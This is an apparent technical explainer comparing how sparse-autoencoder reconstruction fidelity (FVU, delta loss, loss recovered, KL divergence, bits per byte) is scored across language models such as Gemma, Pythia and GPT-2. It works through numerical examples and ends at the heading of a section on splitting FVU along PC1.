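# Comparing Sparse-Autoencoder Reconstruction Fidelity Across Language Models

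## What does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct, and how is its fidelity scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the language model (the subject model) and approximates it as a sum of a few learned directions. The method became popular because single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, whereas the learned directions often correspond to something a person can name, such as punctuation marks or female first names. The approximation nearly always loses some information, and fidelity scores measure how much.

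### Tokens, layers and sites

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes the input to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the vector that one token produces at one layer, called an activation. An SAE therefore handles one token at a time, although the activation usually carries information about earlier tokens because the language model has already mixed it in.

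Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two working parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

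$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps for simplicity. Substitute each layer into the next, and $h_\ell$ turns out to be the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far.

A layer has three natural sites from which to take an activation: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The SAE has a different reconstruction task at each. An MLP output is one block's contribution, while the residual stream after twenty layers is the sum of forty such contributions and the starting vector. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They report that the raw length of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers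 and sites, so they rescaled the activations before training to make one group of settings work everywhere. A raw squared error of 50 could therefore mean an excellent reconstruction at one site and a useless one at another. A score that is comparable between sites has to divide the error by a reference quantity, and much of the trouble with fidelity scores comes from the choice of that quantity.

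### The encoder, the sparse code and the decoder

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers. The SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list of $M$ non-negative numbers $f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns that list back into a vector $\hat{x}$ of the original size:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The $W$s are matrices of learned weights, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the $M$ entries belongs to one latent. The list $f(x)$ is the sparse code: it records which latents are active on this token and how strongly. The decoder's work is plain addition. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, and

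$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where all but a few of the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

$M$ is the width of the SAE, and $M/d$ is its expansion factor. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used widths of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has $d = 768$ dimensions, so the expansion factors ran from 4 to 32. The widest SAEs in Gemma Scope have about a million latents.

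With more latents than dimensions, copying $x$ perfectly is easy if the SAE may use as many of them as it likes. The training loss therefore has a second term that puts a price on using latents. In the original recipe it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of the sparse code, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. This sum, or L1 norm, stands in for the number of active latents, which is the quantity researchers would ideally penalize. The count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at isolated points, so it gives gradient descent no signal, whereas the L1 norm has a useful gradient.

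The L1 penalty, used in place of a count of active latents, has two side effects. An SAE could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser by shrinking every entry and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, so the directions are usually fixed at length one. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate latent activations, and this shrinkage is harder to remove. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single latent, a target value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The SAE then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, whose minimum is at $f = 1/2$, so it reconstructs only half the target even though the same latent could reconstruct it perfectly.

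Much of the later work on SAE architectures looks for ways around this. The main designs enforce sparsity as follows.

- A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty sets negative encoder outputs to zero and charges for the total size of the rest, which pushes weak latents down to zero.
- A Gated autoencoder makes the on-or-off decision in one branch and estimates the strength in another, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first.
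- A JumpReLU autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest untouched, and penalises the count of active latents directly by way of an approximate gradient.
- A TopK autoencoder, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token, zeroes the others and needs no penalty at all.
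- A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others, and switches to a single fixed threshold after training.
- A Matryoshka autoencoder, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, borrows its sparsity rule from another design (BatchTopK, in the Gemma experiments) and adds the demand that the first $m_1$ latents reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width, with the loss summing the errors of all these nested reconstructions.

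How sparsity is set matters when comparing scores. With TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, the researcher chooses the average number of active latents in advance. With ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders in their usual form, the researcher sets a penalty and finds out afterwards how sparse the result is. Even at the same average, the number of active latents can vary widely between tokens. The BatchTopK autoencoder of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda activated one latent on some tokens and more than eighty on others. The marker that opens a text was among the tokens with the fewest active latents.

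### Scores at the level of the activation

Sparsity has its own measure, L0, the average number of active latents per token. Over $N$ tokens it is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\{\, j : f_j(x_i) > 0 \,\}\bigr| .$$

Lower means sparser. L0 does not measure fidelity, but no fidelity score means much without it.

The most common activation-level score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a very lazy competitor, one that ignores its input and always answers with the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

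$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2} .$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, and an FVU of one means it does no better than predicting the mean activation every time. Variance explained is one minus FVU.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (4, 2) |
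|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| (4, 2) | (4, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | (5, 4) | 1 | 8 |

The errors add up to 3 and the distances from the mean to 16, so FVU is 3/16, or about 0.19, and the SAE explains about 81% of the variance. The middle token adds nothing to the denominator because it sits on the mean. Activations far from the mean add the most, so when one direction carries nearly all the variance, an SAE can do well on FVU while reconstructing the other directions badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but miss a third of the variance that remains once the dominant direction is removed.

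Papers also define normalised error in slightly different ways. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines FVU as $\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Read literally, this formula subtracts the average error before squaring, so it ignores a constant offset in the reconstruction and gives 0.17 instead of 0.19 for the example above. *SharedSAE* (2026) evaluates with the pooled formula given here but trains on the squared error of each token divided by that token's own squared length, averaged over tokens. For the three tokens above, this is about 0.11. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every activation and every reconstruction leaves the errors and FVU unchanged, but reduces the per-token quantity to about 0.005 because the vectors are longer. A reader who sees "normalised error" in two papers therefore has to check which formula each one uses. Gao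 and colleagues also rescale every activation to length one before computing any error, which stops a few very long vectors from dominating.

### Scores at the level of behaviour

FVU doesn't measure how well the subject model can still predict text when it uses the reconstructions. An SAE might miss a small component on which the next prediction depends, or accurately reconstruct a large one that has no effect on the later layers. To test this, researchers splice the SAE into the subject model. They run the model on some text up to the chosen site, replace each activation there with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on the reconstructions.

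They then look at the model's cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE}$, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Delta loss is the rise that splicing causes:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{spliced}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}} .$$

Lieberum and colleagues use this as their primary measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one. They compute both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks the two measures the same way for Qwen3-1.7B. Both papers do so because variance explained does not measure the downstream effects of errors.

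A delta loss of 0.2 is hard to read on its own. Loss recovered turns it into a percentage by measuring it against a worst case, zero ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{spliced}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}} .$$

Suppose the clean loss is 2.0, the spliced loss 2.2 and the zero-ablated loss 10. The SAE then recovers $1 - 0.2/8$, or 97.5%. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and zero means that it does no better than zero-ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the score can be negative, when the reconstruction raises the loss more than zero-ablation does. Some works, such as *SharedSAE*, replace the zeros with the mean activation. If mean-ablation raised the loss only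 to 4.0, the same SAE would recover 90%. Any oddity in the baseline loss therefore affects the percentage, and that loss depends on the subject model, not on the SAE.

Both of these scores attend only to the token that really came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of predictions. With $p$ for the clean model's probabilities over its vocabulary and $q$ for those after splicing,

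$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} ,$$

averaged over tokens. Take a vocabulary of three words, where the clean model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the spliced model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first word is the one that comes next, the loss is identical and delta loss is zero. The KL divergence is about 0.42 in natural-log units, because the SAE has swapped the model's second and third choices. KL also cannot fall below zero, while delta loss can, on any token where a bad reconstruction happens to nudge the model towards the right answer. It therefore seems the stricter test of whether the model behaves as it did before, as opposed to whether it predicts text equally well.

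Squared error and downstream measures agree fairly closely within one family of autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that squared error follows a clean power law with both delta loss and KL divergence when L0 is fixed and only the size of the autoencoder changes. However, the relation depends on the SAE architecture, as their TopK autoencoders did less downstream damage than others at the same squared error. It also broke when they changed $k$ after training. FVU is therefore a reasonable guide to behaviour within a family of autoencoders, but a less reliable one across families.

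### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

For a given design and width, an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately when more latents are allowed to be active, so fidelity trades off against sparsity. Researchers measure this tradeoff by training a series of SAEs that differ only in $\lambda$ or $k$ and plotting the fidelity of each against its L0. The best fidelity at each L0 forms a curve called the sparsity–fidelity frontier. A better method shifts the whole curve instead of just reaching a different point on it, as changing $\lambda$ or $k$ does.

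Normalised squared error can vary considerably with the autoencoder's settings, even when the subject model stays the same. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error on GPT-4 activations as a function of the number of latents and the number active at once, $k$. Substituting values into their published fit gives an error of roughly 0.42 for 131,072 latents with $k = 32$. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers the error to about 0.34, while keeping $k$ at 32 and using eight times as many latents lowers it to about 0.36.

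This is why a single point on the frontier is weak evidence about a method. An SAE with an FVU of 0.15 at an L0 of 100 may come from a better method than one with 0.20 at an L0 of 50, a worse method, or the same method set to a different sparsity. Frontiers can also cross, so the ranking of two methods can depend on L0. When Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK had the lower squared error at all three but the lower delta loss only at 16. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of standard tests for SAEs, therefore advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, each alongside a directly comparable baseline.

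Comparisons of squared error need to account for width as well as L0. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing errors across widths is unfair because a wider autoencoder has a looser bottleneck, since choosing 32 latents out of a million conveys more information than choosing 32 out of a thousand. In the extreme case they describe, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token explains nothing but can reconstruct every activation perfectly, because it has a latent for every possible direction.

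The three-token example shows this on a small scale. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ and three latents can use the three activations, each scaled to length one, as its encoder and decoder directions. Each activation then has its largest dot product with its own direction, and that product equals the activation's length. The autoencoder selects the matching latent, multiplies its direction by that length and returns the activation exactly. L0 is 1, FVU is 0, and splicing changes nothing. The result can't be beaten on either axis, but the autoencoder is only a list of the data. Gao and colleagues remark that at infinite width, TopK autoencoders are already optimal before training, when the encoder is the transpose of the decoder.

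No real SAE is close to that limit, but the limit shows that fidelity at a given L0 cannot be the only goal. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

### What a score is a score of

Every number defined above is measured on a particular combination of subject model, layer, site, text and autoencoder, which varies even among studies of the same subject model. Here are three set-ups for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

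| | Lieberum and colleagues | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | *Train One Sparse Autoencoder* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 (among others), counting from zero | 12 | "12th" |
| Width | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Training text | Gemma 1's pretraining mix | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
| Training tokens | 4 to 16 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Main fidelity score | Delta loss | Normalised squared error and rise in loss | FVU |

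Even the layer is uncertain by one, because layer 12 is the thirteenth layer if the count starts at zero. If an SAE from the first column and one from the third had different FVUs, the difference could not be due to the language model, because both columns use Gemma 2 2B.

When SAEs trained on two different language models get different fidelity scores, we can't tell why from the scores alone. Suppose an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained in one model and 20% in another. The second model's activations may be harder to write as a combination of a few directions, which would be worth knowing about the model. But the second SAE may instead have had fewer latents per dimension, less training, or a layer that is harder to reconstruct. Or both SAEs may have done equally good work, and the divisor (the variance for FVU, the zero-ablated loss for loss recovered) may be larger in one model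 than in the other.

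## Does the same downstream-loss score mean the same thing in two language models?

The divisor in loss recovered is the rise in loss under zero ablation, which depends only on the subject model. This rise varies greatly between models. If two SAEs increase the loss of their respective models by the same amount, the SAE whose model has the larger rise under zero ablation gets the higher score.

### How bad is a vector of zeros?

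Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the raw losses behind their scores for Gated and ReLU autoencoders, so anyone can look up the divisor. The models they studied included Gemma-7B, from Google's first Gemma series, and Pythia-2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The losses are in nats (natural-log units) per token.

| Subject model and site | Clean loss | Loss after zero ablation (layer in brackets) |
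|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream | 2.54 | 16.2 (6), 30.4 (13), 19.6 (20), 12.5 (27) |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output | 2.54 | 2.78 (6), 2.59 (13), 2.69 (20), 26.1 (27) |
| Gemma-7B, attention output | 2.54 | 2.73 (6), 2.56 (13), 2.57 (20), 3.08 (27) |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream | 1.97 | 13.0 (4), 10.7 (12), 11.7 (16), 10.5 (20), 27.9 (28) |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output | 1.97 | 2.05 (4), 2.02 (12), 2.01 (16), 2.10 (20), 2.01 (28) |
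| Pythia-2.8B, attention output | 1.97 | 2.04 (4), 2.01 (12), 2.00 (16), 2.03 (20), 1.98 (28) |

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer. Setting one attention or MLP output to zero removes only that component's contribution to the residual stream, so the loss usually barely changes. The MLP output at Gemma-7B's last layer is an exception, where the loss changes a lot.

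Replacing the residual stream with zeros after Gemma-7B's last layer, layer 27, gives a loss of 12.5 because the model then assigns the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With about 256,000 tokens, such a uniform guess has a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. At layer 13 the loss is 30.4, which is far worse than uniform guessing and is possible only if the model puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. An SAE at layer 13 that reduced Gemma-7B to uniform guessing would therefore "recover" 64% of the loss, while the same outcome at layer 27 would score about zero.

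The effect can reverse a ranking even within one model. In Pythia-2.8B, a Gated autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 20, with an L0 of 38.7, recovered 95.1% of the loss. Another of the same width at layer 28, with an L0 of 46.6, recovered 97.6%. But the one at layer 28 raised the loss by 0.63 nats, and the one at layer 20 raised it by 0.42. The score at layer 28 is higher because replacing the activations there with zeros raises the loss by 25.9 nats, compared with 8.5 at layer 20.

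The percentage of loss recovered and the increase in loss can also rank autoencoders from different models in opposite orders. Two Gated autoencoders on the residual stream, each with an L0 of about 16, show this. The one at layer 20 of Gemma-7B recovered 97.7% and raised the loss by 0.393 nats, while the one at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B recovered 95.9% and raised the loss by 0.354 nats. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the Gemma autoencoder had four times as many latents and the two models processed text sequences of different lengths, but it shows that the reversal occurs in real data. It doesn't occur in every pair. The same Gemma autoencoder does better on both measures than one at layer 20 of Pythia-2.8B with an L0 of 15.4.

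Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. At the attention output of Gemma-7B's layer 27, a Gated autoencoder with an L0 of 16.5 scored 105.7%, and a ReLU autoencoder whose L0 rounded to 0.0 scored 121%. With almost no active latents, the ReLU autoencoder must have been returning nearly the same vector for every token. Replacing the activation at this site with its mean lowered the loss, an anomaly that Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data.

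These problems don't affect the comparison Rajamanoharan and colleagues made. For one model at one site, on the same text, the clean and zero-ablated losses are constants, so loss recovered is delta loss on another scale and ranks SAEs in the same order. The problems arise when someone compares the percentages across layers, sites or models.

### Crowding near 100%

When the divisor is large, ordinary results fall within the top few percent of the scale. One percentage point corresponds to 0.28 nats in the residual stream at Gemma-7B's layer 13, and 0.09 nats at Pythia-2.8B's layer 12. On the same layer, an SAE that scores 98% increases the loss twice as much as one that scores 99%.

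*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports eight baseline autoencoders whose loss-recovered scores are crowded between 0.951 and 0.970, although their L0 ranges from 118 to 410. Their scores for feature absorption (the tendency of a general latent to stay inactive where a more specific one activates instead) range from 0.74 to 0.97. The loss-recovered scores may be close partly because the eight autoencoders are about equally faithful. Delta losses would make that easier to judge.

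A loss-recovered score close to 1 does not by itself show that a reconstruction preserves a model's predictive behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) draws that conclusion for two models, one of them Gemma 2 9B. It averages loss recovered over all layers and describes values close to 1.0 as near-lossless. The average also combines layers at which a percentage point may correspond to very different amounts of loss.

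Mean ablation disrupts the model less than zero ablation and is a more sensible baseline for the residual stream. It doesn't make scores comparable across models, though, because the loss after mean ablation still depends on the subject model. At Gemma-7B's layer 27 attention output, mean ablation lowers the loss, so the divisor would be negative and the score meaningless. Recent papers such as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) still divide by the zero-ablation gap, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores from the two conventions are not comparable.

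### Two models, three orderings

Delta loss is a possible replacement because it has no ablation baseline. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two models that have different baselines and cut text into tokens of different lengths.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss (nats per token) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero-ablated loss | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Spliced loss | 3.14 | 2.15 |
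| Loss recovered | 98.0% | **98.5%** |
| Delta loss (nats per token) | **0.14** | 0.15 |
| Average bytes per token | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Delta loss (bits per byte) | 0.058 | **0.048** |

These rows compare the same two SAEs in the same two models, with the better score in each pair in bold. The SAE in model B is more faithful by loss recovered, but the SAE in model A is more faithful by delta loss. Model B's SAE is ahead again when delta loss is measured per byte of text instead of per token.

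The last reversal comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the language model. Each model family has its own tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's has about 50,000 entries, a fifth as many as Gemma's. A larger vocabulary generally includes longer tokens, so the model makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each one covers more of it.

Suppose one model's tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" whole and another's splits it into "un", "believ" and "able". The first model gives the word a probability of 1/8. The second gives each of the three pieces a probability of 1/2, which also multiplies out to 1/8. Both models predict the word equally well, but the loss is 2.08 nats per token in the first and 0.69 in the second. If splicing in an SAE halves the probability of the whole word in both models, delta loss is 0.69 nats per token in the first and 0.23 in the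 second, a threefold difference for the same damage.

Bits per byte removes the dependence on token length by dividing the total loss by the amount of text. A text of $N$ tokens with $b$ bytes per token has a total loss of $N \cdot \mathrm{CE}$ nats over $N \cdot b$ bytes. A bit is $\ln 2$ nats, so

$$\text{delta loss in bits per byte} = \frac{\Delta}{b \ln 2}.$$

The added loss in bits per byte is $0.14/(3.5 \times 0.693)$ for model A and $0.15/(4.5 \times 0.693)$ for model B. In the "unbelievable" example, both models lose one bit over twelve bytes.

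Converting to bits per byte could reverse the order of the real pair above. Gemma-7B's delta loss was 11% larger than Pythia-2.8B's, but it would be smaller per byte if Gemma's tokens were more than 11% longer on average. That is quite possible, since Gemma's vocabulary is five times as large.

To compare bits per byte, researchers have to measure the average token length $b$ on the evaluation text itself and use the same text for both models, because a tokenizer that is efficient on English prose may be inefficient on code or Korean. Sparsity also has to be converted from per token to per byte. An L0 of 50 per token is 14.3 active latents per byte in model A and 11.1 in model B, so model B's SAE uses fewer active latents for the same text even though the two L0 values are identical. A frontier that plots loss per byte against L0 per token would hide that difference.

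Unlike delta loss, loss recovered doesn't need the conversion, because token length cancels when one per-token loss is divided by another from the same model on the same text. But it depends on an arbitrary baseline, which delta loss doesn't use.

### Compute-equivalent loss

Even in bits per byte, it is hard to tell whether a given rise in loss is large. Gao and colleagues proposed expressing the rise as lost pretraining compute. They splice the SAE into the subject model, measure the loss, and work out how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to that same loss. They report this as a fraction of the subject model's pretraining compute.

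The conversion from loss to training compute relies on a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family. The curve flattens at high compute, where a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation.

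An invented curve shows how both figures can be true of one SAE. Let $r$ be the fraction of the full compute, and let the family's loss be

$$L(r) = 1.5 + 0.5\, r^{-0.1}.$$

With full compute, $r = 1$ and the loss is 2.0. Suppose the spliced loss is 2.13 and the zero-ablated loss is 9.2. Loss recovered is then $1 - 0.13/7.2$, or 98.2%. Setting $L(r) = 2.13$ to find the equivalent compute gives $r^{-0.1} = 0.63/0.5 = 1.26$, so $r = 1.26^{-10}$, or about 0.10.

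If the exponent were 0.2 instead of 0.1, as in a model family that improves faster with compute, $r$ would be $1.26^{-5}$, or about 0.32, even with the same clean, spliced and zero-ablated losses. The same delta loss therefore corresponds to losing 90% of the compute in one family and 68% in the other. This difference is appropriate if $r$ is meant to measure how much of a model's training survives the splice, but if $r$ is meant to measure the SAE alone, it makes the score depend on another property of the subject model.

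An advantage of the metric for comparisons between model families is that it doesn't depend on the tokenizer's units. The spliced loss and the curve come from the same tokenizer, so multiplying every loss by a constant leaves $r$ unchanged.

Its main drawback is that computing it requires more than the SAE and the subject model. It also requires a family of smaller models trained in the same way, with losses precise enough to fit a curve. A laboratory that trained the subject model will probably have one already. Outside researchers may have to use whatever sizes the developer released, and if those differ in training data or recipe as well as in compute, the curve won't isolate the effect of compute. This seems more a practical inconvenience than an objection in principle, since smaller models take much less compute to train than the large one and many model series include them.

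A more basic worry is that compute-equivalent loss may not be comparable between sites. Splicing into one attention output usually changes the loss so little that even a poor SAE would keep nearly all the compute, whereas a good SAE on the residual stream could lose most of it. Rescaling by the compute that remains after ablating the site would bring back the arbitrary baseline that the metric was meant to remove. Every score based on downstream loss has this difficulty, because some sites affect the loss more than others. Compute-equivalent loss is most useful for comparing SAEs on the residual stream at similar depths, in model families with good scaling curves.

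The 10% figure has since become a standard warning. Shu and colleagues cite it in their survey as a reason to doubt the accuracy of SAEs as interpretability tools, but they don't compute it for another model. The figure comes from one measurement on one GPT-4 autoencoder at one layer, so it is better not to treat it as typical of SAEs.

### Equal activation error, unequal damage

Given these problems with downstream loss, a researcher might fall back on squared error and assume that equal error means roughly equal damage. The assumption fails because a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. For a small error $e$ in the activation at one token, the change in the model's predictions is approximately

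$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e ,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Take an activation with two dimensions, where $F$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of length 0.5 along the sensitive dimension gives a KL divergence of 0.125. The same length along the other dimension gives 0.00125, and a random direction averages about 0.063. FVU treats all of them alike.

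In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors fall in harmful directions, using SAEs with an expansion factor of 32 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point the same distance away, and compared how much each substitution changed the model's predictions. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer, and he called the errors pathological. For SAEs on attention outputs the ratio was lower, from 0.9 to 1.7. The gap on the residual stream persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token in each text, so errors building up across tokens could not be the whole explanation.

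But a random point may be too easy a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction in 768 dimensions points mostly along directions the model hardly uses. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that rotating a real GPT-2 small activation in a random direction barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Moving it towards another real activation had an effect sooner. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to random ones.

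Heimersheim later lost some confidence in the comparison of directions. Moving from activation $x$ towards activation $y$ adds a multiple of $y - x$, which partly removes $x$, and this removal might account for much of the effect. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, neither of them $x$, as the direction. They also used synthetic activations with the same covariance as real ones, and then reran Gurnee's test.

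His result held up against purely random directions, but most of the gap closed against the more realistic ones. At layer 6, the SAEs changed the predictions about as much as the covariance-matched directions did, although the agreement varied considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the follow-up work found the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim reported. Overall, the evidence suggests that SAE errors in GPT-2 small do about as much harm as other realistic changes of the same length, and considerably more than random noise.

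Engels and colleagues also studied the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They then spliced in the linearly predictable part and the remainder separately. Each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, and neither was unusually harmful for its size. This is some evidence that, for a given SAE, the size of the error is a reasonable guide to how much it raises the loss.

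Changing the SAE can break that link. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments at layer 6, errors from sparser ordinary SAEs changed the predictions more than errors of the same length from less sparse ones. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, tend to combine large squared error with low KL divergence, evidently because their errors lie in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

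The dependence on sparsity helps explain why the power law that Gao and colleagues found between squared error and downstream loss comes with the condition that L0 stays fixed. Write the law as

$$\Delta \approx c\,E^{\,p},$$

where $E$ is normalised squared error. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $p$, and halving $E$ always multiplies delta loss by $2^{-p}$. The law lets a researcher predict the downstream benefit of a wider autoencoder from its squared error. But the constants $c$ and $p$ come from SAEs of one design on one subject model, and a change of SAE architecture is already enough to move the line.

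Changing the subject model also changes the sensitivity matrix, the zero point of the loss and usually the tokenizer. An FVU of 0.2 would imply the same delta loss in Gemma and Pythia only if $c$ and $p$ were the same in both models. To check this, researchers would have to fit the line separately in each model, using the same SAE design and L0 and measuring delta loss in bits per byte on the same text.

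## Can one dominant direction make variance explained look high?

Yes. In the middle layers of many common language models, nearly all the variance of the activations can lie along a single direction, and an SAE reconstructs that direction with almost no error. Total FVU is then tiny even when the SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly.

### Massive activations

A few enormous values create the dominant direction. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them massive activations, where "activation" means one number in a token's vector, not the whole vector. It counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 numbers with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was about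 2,600.

These values occur in the same few dimensions regardless of the text, and only at certain tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". They appear suddenly in an early layer and fade in the last few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that their direction stays stable once they form. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a token develops them when one number in its vector passes a threshold at the input to a particular MLP block.

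The language model depends on these values. When Sun and colleagues set the four in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model could no longer predict text. Setting them to their averages over many texts left its predictions as good as before, so the values work as constants. The values draw attention to their tokens, which then serve as attention sinks, where an attention head can direct its weight when it has little to contribute.

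A small calculation shows how such rare values can dominate the variance. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens sit at a distance $D$ from all the others along one direction, and the variance in all other directions adds up to $s^2$. The variance along the first direction is $p(1-p)D^2$, so its share of the total is

$$w_1 = \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2 + s^2}.$$

If one token in a hundred is special, $D = 1{,}000$ and $s^2 = 300$, the share is 9,900/10,200, or 97%. This direction is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

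Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for squared length measured from zero instead of from the mean. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Projecting every activation onto the first token's direction captures at least $M$, and the best direction captures at least as much. One direction therefore holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total, which is 95% if $M$ is twenty times $R$. To test what causes this concentration in LLaMA3 8B, they deleted the first MLP block's contribution to the first token. That token's activation was then at most twice as long as the others, and the concentration largely disappeared.

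### Splitting FVU along PC1

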